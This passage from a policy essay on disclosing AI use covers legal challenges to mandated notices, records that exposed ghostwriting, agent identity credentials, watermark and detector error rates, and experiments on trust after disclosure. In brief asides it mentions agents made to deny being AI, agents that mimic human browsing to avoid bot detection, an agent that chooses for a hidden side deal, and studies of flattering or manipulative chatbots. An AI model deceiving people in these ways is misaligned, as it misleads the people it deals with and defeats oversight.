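The closest comparison is a New York law that requires retailers that use personal data to set individual prices to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law firm Benesch reports that in October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law under *Zauderer* because the notice is factual and uncontroversial. The retailers have appealed. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, they argue that the notice is controversial because some customers may dislike such pricing. If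 the appeals court accepts this argument, a notice that AI wrote a letter could be open to the same challenge.

Other judges have been less lenient. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes AI developers summarize their training data, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* and thought xAI might eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to require facts rather than judgments. The insurer knows that an AI system wrote its letter, but it could reasonably refuse to print a warning that AI letters may be unreliable, because that is an opinion. Courts have struck down mandatory warnings that glyphosate may cause cancer, because scientists disagree about the risk.

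Political speech and satire have much stronger protection. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* describes a ruling against a California law on AI-altered election content, which exempted satire only if it was labeled. The court held that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* (2026) reports a similar challenge by the same satirical website.

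An American disclosure duty would thus be safest from constitutional challenge if it applied to businesses that sell things or serve customers, which covers the insurer and most haggling agents. It would be much harder to defend for the politician's speech, and the condolence note is not commercial speech. The practical objections also weigh against requiring disclosure in these last two cases.

### When everyone uses AI

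A label becomes less informative as the thing it describes becomes more common. If one letter in ten involves AI, readers learn something from the words "written with AI", but if 95 in 100 do, they could have guessed. Critics can fairly say that a law requiring such labels would impose a permanent burden even though the labels would only be useful for a time.

The objection is stronger against labels for any AI use than against a notice that nobody reviewed a letter, because companies may all use the same software and still differ in how much they check. If every insurer drafts its letters with AI but only half have someone compare them with the file, customers would learn something useful from a notice about review. Disclosure also remains useful for as long as people underestimate AI use. When Zhu and Molnar told some participants that AI might have written Alex's email, those participants'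 ratings implied that they put the chance at only about 19%.

Unreviewed letters may eventually become the norm too. A notice would then be more informative on the rare letters that a person had checked. Customers would value that notice, so companies would have a reason to put it even on letters like Maria's, which somebody approved in nine seconds.

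## How concealed AI use can be found and checked

A notice that a person checked a letter is useful only if someone can find out when it is false. Editors seldom discovered ghostwriting by reading the articles. Langdon-Neuner writes that the few known cases were exposed by uncommon events, such as a whistleblower, a court order to produce documents or an academic who refused to sign.

### What exposed hidden authors

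Court cases brought out the Wyeth and Monsanto documents. The whistleblower in the Neurontin case, David Franklin, worked for the manufacturer and sought legal advice because he feared retaliation. David Healy, an academic, received a finished review article with a request to put his name on it. He thought it exaggerated the drug's benefits and sent back his own version. The company preferred the original, which made commercial points that his version lacked, and a journal published it under another scientist's name. Healy disclosed that scientist's identity. The same scientist later submitted an article to the journal where Langdon-Neuner was managing editor, and Langdon-Neuner made inquiries.

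Gøtzsche and colleagues did not need an informant to find omitted authors, because they could use the ethics committees' copies of the trial protocols. A reader can tell that a paper has left out its statistician only by comparing it with the protocol.

All these discoveries depended on a record that the people hiding the author did not control or could not erase. Wyeth's staff wrote their own emails, but a court could make the company hand them over. Healy had seen the company's draft, and the ethics committees had the protocols. A Word file's properties are weaker evidence because the sender can edit them before submission, as one medical writer's client requested.

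### Open Payments

The US Open Payments database lets anyone make this kind of comparison for doctors' financial ties. Congress created it through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010. Drug and device manufacturers, and organizations that buy supplies for groups of hospitals, must report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians such as nurse practitioners, and teaching hospitals. Under this payer-side reporting, the duty falls on the company that pays rather than on the doctor, who might prefer to keep quiet.

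Suppose a company pays a cardiologist $4,000 for a talk in May. Under the process described in the *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the company has to report the payment by the end of the following March. The cardiologist then has about six weeks to review the entry and can dispute it with the company. CMS publishes the payment by June 30, even if the cardiologist does nothing.

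CMS published 17.07 million Open Payments records for 2025, totaling $14.67 billion. Most of the money was for research, and $3.92 billion went to general payments, which include meals, travel and consulting fees, according to PALTmed's *CMS publishes program year 2025 Open Payments data*.

CMS can fine companies for late, inaccurate or incomplete reports, but it fined none in the 2025 fiscal year. It sent nine warning letters and completed four audits. Three of the audits found minor problems or none, and CMS had not decided what to do about the fourth. Companies may be reporting well, but about 1,800 companies and organizations file reports, and four audits are far too few to show that.

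### Comparing doctors' declarations with the database

Medical journals and conferences ask authors to declare their financial ties, so researchers can compare these declarations with what companies reported. Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians*, combined 40 studies that made this comparison, most of them using Open Payments. Typically, 81% of articles had at least one author who had left something out. In studies that counted individual authors instead, the figure was 66%, ranging from 8% to 99% across studies.

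The figure for articles is higher partly because an article is counted if any one of its authors left something out. If each of five authors independently had a 25% chance of leaving something out, 76% of their articles would contain an omission. The studies varied so much that neither average is a reliable guide to a particular field.

The missing payments were mostly small. They made up about a third of the money, and most were for food, drink, travel or lodging. Authors most often explained that they had thought a payment irrelevant. They may have been sincere, but Taheri and colleagues found that in the typical study 45% of the undeclared payments were related to the work.

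The choice of denominator can make the same behavior look mild or serious. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* examined 683 speakers and other authors at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024, and found that 82 had a significant financial tie and declared nothing. They were 12% of everyone examined, but half of the 165 people who had a significant tie. In *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, 149 American physicians had received more than $100 from industry, and only 28 of them declared a conflict.

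A mismatch gives an editor a specific question to ask, which editors did not have when they suspected ghostwriting. It does not prove that the doctor is at fault, since companies can also make mistakes in their reports.

### Whether payments changed

Companies might also pay doctors less when the public can see the payments. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) tested this in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*. They compared payments by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019 in Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with payments in neighboring states, where public disclosure was new. The average number of doctors who received meals fell by nearly 900 a year in the neighboring states, relative to Massachusetts and to Minnesota. In their main analysis, they found no significant change in payments for travel.

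The design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because a national trend would affect both groups of states. But it covers only four companies, and two states are a small control group. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found a different pattern, with more payments to surgeons but a smaller typical payment. Research payments did not change.

In *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, Lexchin (2026) concludes that there is mixed evidence that disclosure affects payments and no evidence that it affects what doctors prescribe. In the first five years of the Open Payments database, twenty large medical technology companies together more than tripled their payments to doctors. Open Payments is therefore much better at revealing relationships between doctors and companies than at reducing them.

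Its strength is that doctors cannot opt out. In most countries with such databases, drug industry associations run them, and many let doctors withhold their names. Lexchin reports that in the United Kingdom only an estimated 55% of payments appear under an individual's name.

Open Payments covers payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals, so it would probably have missed the fees that Wyeth paid DesignWrite for ghostwriting. A comparable system for AI would have to record the work the software did, not just that a company had bought a subscription.

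### Records that AI agents could leave

An agent identifier is a checkable credential that shows a message or action came from an AI agent and identifies the agent's principal. The tools in use in late 2026 mostly do only part of this.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Who holds the record | Privacy cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider log | What the AI system received and produced, and when | What the user did with the text afterwards | The AI provider | Exposes private conversations and files | In use, but practices vary |
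| Signed web request | Which service sent the request | Who the user is or what they allowed | The website | Reveals that the visitor uses an AI service | In use by some agents; the standard is a draft |
| Hashed user ID | That requests came from the same account | The account holder's name | The provider and the website | Lets a website link a person's visits | Available to some websites |
| Delegation credential | Who authorized the agent, for what and until when | Whether the agent served the principal well | The issuer and the recipient | Reveals the principal and perhaps the instructions | Mostly proposed |
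| Attestation in an EU digital wallet | An agent's verified identity and authority | Whether the agent served the principal well | The wallet holder, the issuer and the recipient | Ties the agent's actions to a verified identity | Suggested by the European Commission |

A provider's log is the closest equivalent to the company emails that exposed ghostwriters. Suppose the insurer tells a regulator that Maria checks every letter. The insurer's own records might show 400 approvals in an hour, but it could delete them. If the agent runs on the provider's computers, the provider may have a second record of when each draft was ready and when someone released it. The provider isn't fully independent, because the insurer is its customer, and the provider may have erased its log by the time anyone asks for it. Logs can also be scattered across providers, as happened when MJ Rathbun's operator switched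 between several companies' models.

Another option is to give the record to a third party. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes registries that would store agents' cryptographic identifiers and audit logs. An insurer could not quietly edit a log that someone else kept. But a registry that recorded everything people's agents did would hold a detailed account of those people's private lives. The registry could more safely store only proof that a log had not changed, with the log itself kept elsewhere.

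### Signed requests and shared agents

A user-agent string is easy to fake because a website has to take the sender's word for it. A signature is much harder to fake. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes a method that works in three steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own web domain.
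2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a website.
3. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the company's private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, sets out where the public key should be and how an agent can point to it. The document was still a draft in September 2026, although ChatGPT Agent already signed its requests.

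The signature identifies the service, so thousands of its users look the same to the website. If one of them makes fake restaurant bookings, the restaurant's site can either block the whole service or put up with the bookings. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, describes this problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against a single account using a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the user without giving a name.

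The restaurant could block the troublemaker's code and still serve everyone else. It would not know whom to bill, but it could give the code to the provider, which might be able to find the account. However, a site could also use these codes to recognize an ordinary customer who wanted to browse anonymously. If several sites received the same code, they could combine what they knew about that customer.

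### Credentials that name the principal

A delegation credential also shows whom an agent is acting for. For example, a traveler might allow an agent to spend up to $300 on a hotel room before Friday, and the agent might try to book one for $280 on Thursday. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checks that the hotel could make. The hotel would verify the signature of the company that runs the agent, then confirm that the traveler's permission covers this booking and has not expired or been cancelled. Finally, it would apply its own limits, such as asking the traveler to confirm an unusual purchase, and send a receipt.

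The receipt gives the traveler a separate record, so if the agent books the wrong hotel, the traveler can find out at once and challenge the booking. But a valid credential does not show that the agent chose well. An agent that picked the $280 room because of a side deal with the hotel would pass every check. Reyzelman similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) that knowing who is calling is not enough for a website to decide whether to let the caller in.

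The credential could also give the hotel too much information. If it shows the $300 limit, the hotel has little reason to offer the room for $250. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system that supports selective disclosure, which means proving one fact without revealing the rest. The hotel could then learn that the price was within the limit without learning the limit itself.

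Ramil and colleagues would also tie each agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited time. They add a fingerprint of the agent's model and checks on its behavior, because an operator could register a safe model and secretly run a different one. The scheme is an academic proposal, and its security proofs depend on assumptions about the cryptography and the systems involved.

The European Commission suggests a more official version, in which an agent could prove its identity and its authority to act with an attestation held in an EU Digital Identity Wallet. An attestation is an electronic statement that others can verify. A company might use a European Business Wallet in the same way, but that wallet was still a proposal in July 2026. The Commission gives wallets as an example of how agents could identify themselves and does not require them.

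The easiest way to check whether you are dealing with an AI is to ask it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that AI systems should state what they are whenever a user asks directly. A "yes" is useful, but an operator who wants to hide an agent can try to make it deny being one, so a denial proves little.

### Agents that pass as their users

An agent can avoid all these credentials by working inside its user's browser. Websites used to recognize bots by their internet addresses, traces of automated browsers and impossibly fast requests. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, newer agents can control a browser where the user is already logged in and avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. Loosemore warns that such an agent may look like an ordinary customer to a service.

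Loosemore therefore recommends controlling the action when nobody can tell who is performing it. A bank could limit the size of a transfer, ask the account holder to confirm it and allow time to undo it. These measures would limit the damage from a faulty agent, but they would not reveal that an agent was involved. They suit a bank that mainly wants to prevent unauthorized payments better than an employer who wants to know who wrote a cover letter.

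### Watermarks and AI-text detectors

A watermark is a hidden mark that an AI system puts into its output. In text, the system can slightly favor certain words in a pattern that looks normal to a reader but that the right software can recognize. A detector estimates from the writing itself whether AI produced it, and doesn't need a watermark.

The EU's marking duty also requires providers to offer a means of detection. The European Commission wants marks to survive common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. Until common standards exist, providers may use their own detection tools if those tools work with other providers' tools. The duty does not cover source code, messages that only machines read, or an agent's clicks and web requests, so a watermark can't show whether an agent did someone's shopping.

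A watermark detected by a reliable tool is good evidence that a particular AI system produced the text. If the tool finds no watermark, AI could still have produced the text, because some systems don't add watermarks and rewriting can remove them. Before the EU duty took effect, Staufer and colleagues found that only three of 30 agents supported watermarks or similar marks in the media they generated.

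The evidence for detectors is weaker. When researchers ran detectors on medical and economics papers, the detectors missed most of the papers that disclosed AI use, but AI may have written very little of the text in some of them. Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on texts whose origin they know, and the result may not hold for text from a newer AI model or for a different kind of writing.

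### Why a good detector can still be wrong

Even when a detector's error rates are known and fairly low, most of the accusations it produces can be false. In this invented example, the detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 5% of human-written ones, and an editor runs it on 10,000 texts.

| | One text in five is AI-written | One text in 100 is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts | 2,000 | 100 |
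| AI-written texts flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Human-written texts flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 85% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. When AI-written texts are rare, however, there are so many human-written ones that 5% of them outnumber all the AI-written texts. If *p* is the share of texts written by AI, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is:

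*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

An editor who knew only that the detector catches 90% of AI text could not tell which column applied. A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. In the right-hand column, about 81 AI-written texts and 25 human-written ones would then trigger both detectors, and only 23% of those flags would be wrong. But the same formal, predictable prose may well mislead both detectors, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

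Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI text is than for judging one author. If the detector flags 22% of all texts, the editor can subtract the false-alarm rate and divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20, or one text in five. This works less well when AI text is rare. In the right-hand column, where the detector flags 5.85% of texts, an editor who thought the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5% would conclude that about 2% of the texts were AI-written, twice the true figure.

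A flag is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as earlier drafts or an author's ability to explain the argument, but on its own it is a poor reason to punish anyone.

### Text that someone copies by hand

Agent identifiers are most useful to people who want others to recognize their agents. A traveler's agent can use one to prove that it has permission to book a room, so a website that would otherwise treat it as a malicious bot has a reason to let it in. Someone who wants to hide AI use has no reason to present an identifier.

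Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter, retypes it in a blank document and emails it to an employer. The applicant sent the email, so there is no agent to identify and no request for an agent to sign. Retyping the letter also left behind any metadata attached to the original text. A watermark in the choice of words could survive exact copying, but the applicant could weaken it by rewording the letter. An applicant who wrote a letter without AI would have no credential either, so the employer could not tell the two letters apart by checking for a credential.

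The chatbot provider may still have a log of the original letter. The employer would need to know which provider to ask and have a legal right to see the log, and few employers would go to court over a cover letter. If the applicant ran the AI model on a home computer, there may be no log outside the applicant's control.

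## What disclosure does to those who give it and those who receive it

People who admit to using AI usually lose some trust, even when their work is just as good, so a job applicant who retypes a chatbot's letter has a good reason to keep quiet about it. Recipients often gain less from disclosure than lawmakers hope, because a bare AI label seldom changes what they believe. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on AI-assisted work, chatbots, advertising and human advisers, and only a little concerns agents that act for someone else.

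### The trust penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found in every one that disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Participants who often used AI themselves also trusted people less after a disclosure. Gentler wording did not prevent the loss, even when it said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. An insurer that honestly wrote "Maria checked it against your file" might therefore still lose trust by mentioning the AI.

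Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked for the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a coworker by letter. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, just under the 0.5 that researchers usually call a medium effect. Participants who learned about ChatGPT also considered the director's working practices less typical, and the director less committed and less authentic.

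A dismissal letter is a harsh test, since many people would expect a boss to write one personally. The participants also knew nothing else about the director. A client of ten years might not mind the same admission. Not everyone objects to AI at work. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about an acquaintance who screened job applicants with ChatGPT, 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate.

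If people distrust AI use because it seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as it becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann consider this possible but have not tested it over time. Other researchers have already found exceptions to the penalty. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar penalties in news but mixed results in advertising, all from American, Dutch and British samples. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), an experiment with 396 people, participants were more willing to buy from a company that used an AI instead of a person to ensure it met moral standards. Perhaps they thought an AI had nothing to gain from bending the rules.

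### Why the penalty rewards hiding

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. They suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that disclosing it may therefore be the better policy. But whether disclosure is better depends on how likely the AI use is to be discovered.

Suppose a client's trust in a consultant stands at 100 points, and the consultant would lose 20 points by disclosing AI use and 50 by being exposed. Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. At a 10% chance, the average loss from hiding is 5 points, a quarter of the loss from disclosure. The two losses would be equal only if exposure took away 200 points, twice as much trust as the client had to begin with. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the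 fear of losing trust cannot deter people from hiding AI use that others rarely discover. Schilke and Reimann accordingly warn that a mandatory rule without strong enforcement would burden mainly the people who obey it.

Labels on some people's AI-assisted work may even help those who conceal their own AI use. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the unlabeled ones more believable. If half of all consultants labeled their AI-assisted reports, clients might assume that humans wrote the rest without AI. The same paper describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if they believed the set included both human and AI profiles. The trust penalty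 for disclosure may therefore be greatest while some people use AI and others don't.

Shame also keeps some people from disclosing. A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and others would tell colleagues but not clients. Some respondents, however, wanted to disclose so as not to take more credit than they deserved.

### What authors fear from reviewers

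Researchers who submit papers face a similar choice. Matsubara (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that they may expect a polished manuscript to score lower if it discloses AI use, but may also worry that a journal will ask why they did not use AI if their English is awkward. Matsubara suggests that journals state plainly that properly disclosed AI use does not affect acceptance.

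Some authors protect themselves by being vague about their use of AI. A participant in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* would "keep it high level" because of how readers might react. A vague disclosure may comply with a journal's rule but leave out what a reader would want to know.

It is less clear whether reviewers actually mark such papers down. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites an experiment with research abstracts in which disclosure stopped readers from guessing who had written the text and led them to trust it more. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI as the clearest, and gave those written entirely by AI the lowest marks for quality and trust. This suggests that authors who only used AI to correct their English have less to fear than those who had AI write the text. However, the readers in the experiment were not deciding whether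 to publish a paper, so reviewers may respond differently.

### Chatbots and agents that identify themselves

The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

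The loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. A company in the EU can no longer delay disclosure this way, because Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires it no later than the first interaction. The loss was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, which many more people have now than in 2019.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer field experiment that found a much smaller effect. The voice chatbot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, called 11,000 drivers. Those who heard at the start that the caller was a chatbot were about 11% less likely to respond. This result shows that 79.7% is a poor estimate of the loss disclosure causes in general. It does not prove that people have become more tolerant, because a driver who wants work has more reason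 to stay on the line than someone who picks up a sales call.

Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot filler words and interjections, which made drivers over 5.6% more likely to respond and lengthened the calls by about a quarter. These features helped even when the chatbot had identified itself. But they could also undermine the disclosure, because a driver who missed the opening sentence would hear what sounded like a hesitant human. The European Commission's guidelines address this risk by requiring an agent to disclose again if the other person seems confused.

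The freight chatbot is close to an AI agent because it contacts strangers on a company's behalf. Two other experiments are also relevant to agents. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Their partner was always software. Men cooperated 58% of the time when told it was human and 51% when told it was a language model. An agent that reveals what it is may therefore get a worse deal for its principal, at least from some people.

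Some users may also dislike the Commission's expectation that agents name the person they act for. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people which details a message could acceptably include. Participants accepted fewer identifying details when a personal AI agent sent the message than when a person did. This was true even of those who imagined an agent sharing their own information.

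### What an AI label changes for the recipient

In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effects of its basic notice (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. All knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a banner that stayed on screen. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that goal.

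Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, even though 98% remembered it. Support rose by only 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions. These participants also argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored tougher penalties for it.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence about chatbots that people recognize as AI, but weak evidence about the insurer's letters, because their readers believe Maria wrote them and would learn something new from the label.

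Other experiments also suggest that it matters more to reveal what an AI is doing than what it is:

- In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them. A basic AI label made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) but had little effect on whether people took the AI's advice.
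- In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), exposing an AI agent's manipulative tactics reduced its influence on people's beliefs. People who saw the tactics exposed rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 in a separate group that did not see them (*d* = −0.84).
- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

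A warning that a chatbot may flatter people may help them less than a notice that quotes the chatbot's instructions, because they still have to guess which answers to distrust. Someone who has read that a chatbot will argue for a particular policy knows what to discount. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the company reports, so a dishonest company could state a harmless purpose.

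### Whether readers check more

Labels might also prompt people to check what they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a one-paragraph notice. The longer notice described the AI's tasks, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend tokens to see an article's source and choose whether to subscribe to the news outlet.

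| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked more sources when they saw a notice, but this is weak evidence that the notice was the cause. The analysis included only 34 people, and all of them started with the articles that had no notice, so they may have become more curious about the tokens during the session. Most said they had spent tokens because a topic interested them. About two-thirds preferred the detailed notice, although only the detailed notice discouraged readers from subscribing.

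A label could also distract readers from the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Without a label, they were slightly less confident about the faulty comments than the sound ones (3.79 versus 3.90). With a label naming a human or AI source, that gap was no longer statistically significant. But among the 415 people who had correctly identified their label, the difference between the labeled and unlabeled groups was not significant, so the effect is possible but not established.

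### Messages about health

UC San Diego Health decided to tell patients when AI had helped draft a doctor's reply to them. This disclosure lowers patients' trust if they react like the participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), who saw health information with labels that were sometimes false. They trusted the information most when AI had written it and the label credited a human, and least when a human had written it and the label credited AI.

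A patient who gets an undisclosed AI draft under a doctor's name is in the first of these situations, so the hospital would gain the most trust by hiding the AI. But the gain is small. The label changed the trust score by about 0.15 points, and AI-written text labeled as AI scored 3.78, compared with 3.62 for human-written text overall. A hospital with good AI drafts might therefore disclose them and lose little trust. However, these participants judged general health information, and patients may feel differently about a reply from their own doctor, whose attention is part of what they value.

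### Notices that people overlook

A notice cannot help people who do not see it. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the AI notice before each article, but six of the original 40 did not notice or read it in at least one session. Some of the other participants compared the detailed version with cookie notices, which people accept without reading.

Short labels can also fail because people don't understand them. *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) tested advertising disclosures on 1,791 people. A sentence explaining that the endorser earned a commission made people 2.3 to 2.8 times better at recognizing an advertisement on Pinterest, but not on YouTube. The words "affiliate link" were about half as effective, even when the researchers pointed them out. "AI-assisted" may be just as unclear, because it could mean that AI checked the spelling or wrote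 the whole letter.

Repetition probably makes both problems worse. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their effective notice may become less effective as people get used to it. Their participants saw it during a single conversation, and Prajod's participants took part for about an hour, so neither experiment can show what happens when someone sees a notice several times a day for a year.

### Advisers who disclosed and then exaggerated

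Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Advisers who had better information about the jar suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some advisers in the second group disclosed this conflict of interest and some did not.

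Advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Guessers allowed for this, but not enough, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser who hides the conflict might say $24, and the guesser might settle on $23. An adviser who discloses it might say $30, and the guesser might take off $5 and guess $25. The guess is then $5 too high with disclosure, compared with $3 without it.

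Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found the same pattern when people estimated house prices. They give two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel that having warned people makes it morally acceptable to mislead them. A smaller group of advisers became more restrained because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire.

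Disclosure may also make advice harder for the recipient to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if their client picked the worse one. Among clients who got this bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. They were less likely to follow the advice if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, chose out of the adviser's sight or had time to think.

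Later research has not settled how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) cites some experiments suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm, but argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had a reputation to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can still make advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

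### Who checks after the notice

These experiments involved human advisers with something to gain, so they do not show that an AI system would exaggerate after a disclosure. The more likely parallel is with the people who run it. A manager at the insurer might reason that customers who have read "written by AI" know the letter could be wrong, and so cut the time staff spend checking it. Customers would then have to check the letter themselves, without the file.

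This could leave customers worse off. In the earlier example, 20 of the insurer's letters were wrong, and disclosure cut the number that went unchallenged from 18 to 15. But suppose the insurer now checks less and the number of wrong letters doubles to 40. If a quarter of customers still challenge their letters, 30 of the wrong ones go unchallenged. With these invented rates, disclosure does more harm than good once there are more than 24 wrong letters.

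Disclosure can also make people work harder, depending on what it reveals. Jung's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* reports two field experiments on complaint-handling websites. Employees who knew that customers could see who they were responded faster and more effectively, and customers were more satisfied. Naming Maria as the person who checked a letter might affect her similarly, if she had time to check it. But Jung also found that customers preferred employees from the ethnic majority, so naming employees can expose them to prejudice.

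### Readers are not the only audience

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails because people do not read the notices, do not understand them or do not use them to make better decisions. Each notice may look reasonable by itself, but people face too many to study. Lawmakers keep adding more because a notice costs the government little and offends hardly anyone.

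Much of the evidence on AI labels fits this criticism. In the chatbot experiment, participants who saw the label remembered it but changed their minds as much as the other participants. The criticism is weaker when a notice tells people something unexpected that they can act on, such as the chatbot's instructions.

Disclosure can also work without changing what ordinary readers do. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil on public disclosure in areas such as health and safety. When disclosure helped, it was more often by changing the behavior of the organizations that had to disclose than by changing that of readers. A company may fix a problem rather than publish it, particularly if journalists, competitors or regulators are watching. Researchers can find undeclared payments in Open Payments even if few patients look up their doctors there, and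 the FCC can use iHeart's airplay figures even though listeners never see them.

This defense works best for information that outsiders can collect and compare. A journalist can count the labels on a news site but cannot see the insurer's letters, and each customer sees only one. If the insurer had to publish how many of its letters a person had checked, a journalist could question a low figure, and a competitor could advertise a higher one.

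## Who should owe the duty and what would make it hold

If an insurer had to publish how many of its letters a person had checked, it could give a false figure. Whether it told the truth would depend on who was legally responsible for the figure, who else had records that could contradict it, and whether lying cost more than it saved.

### Five candidates for the duty

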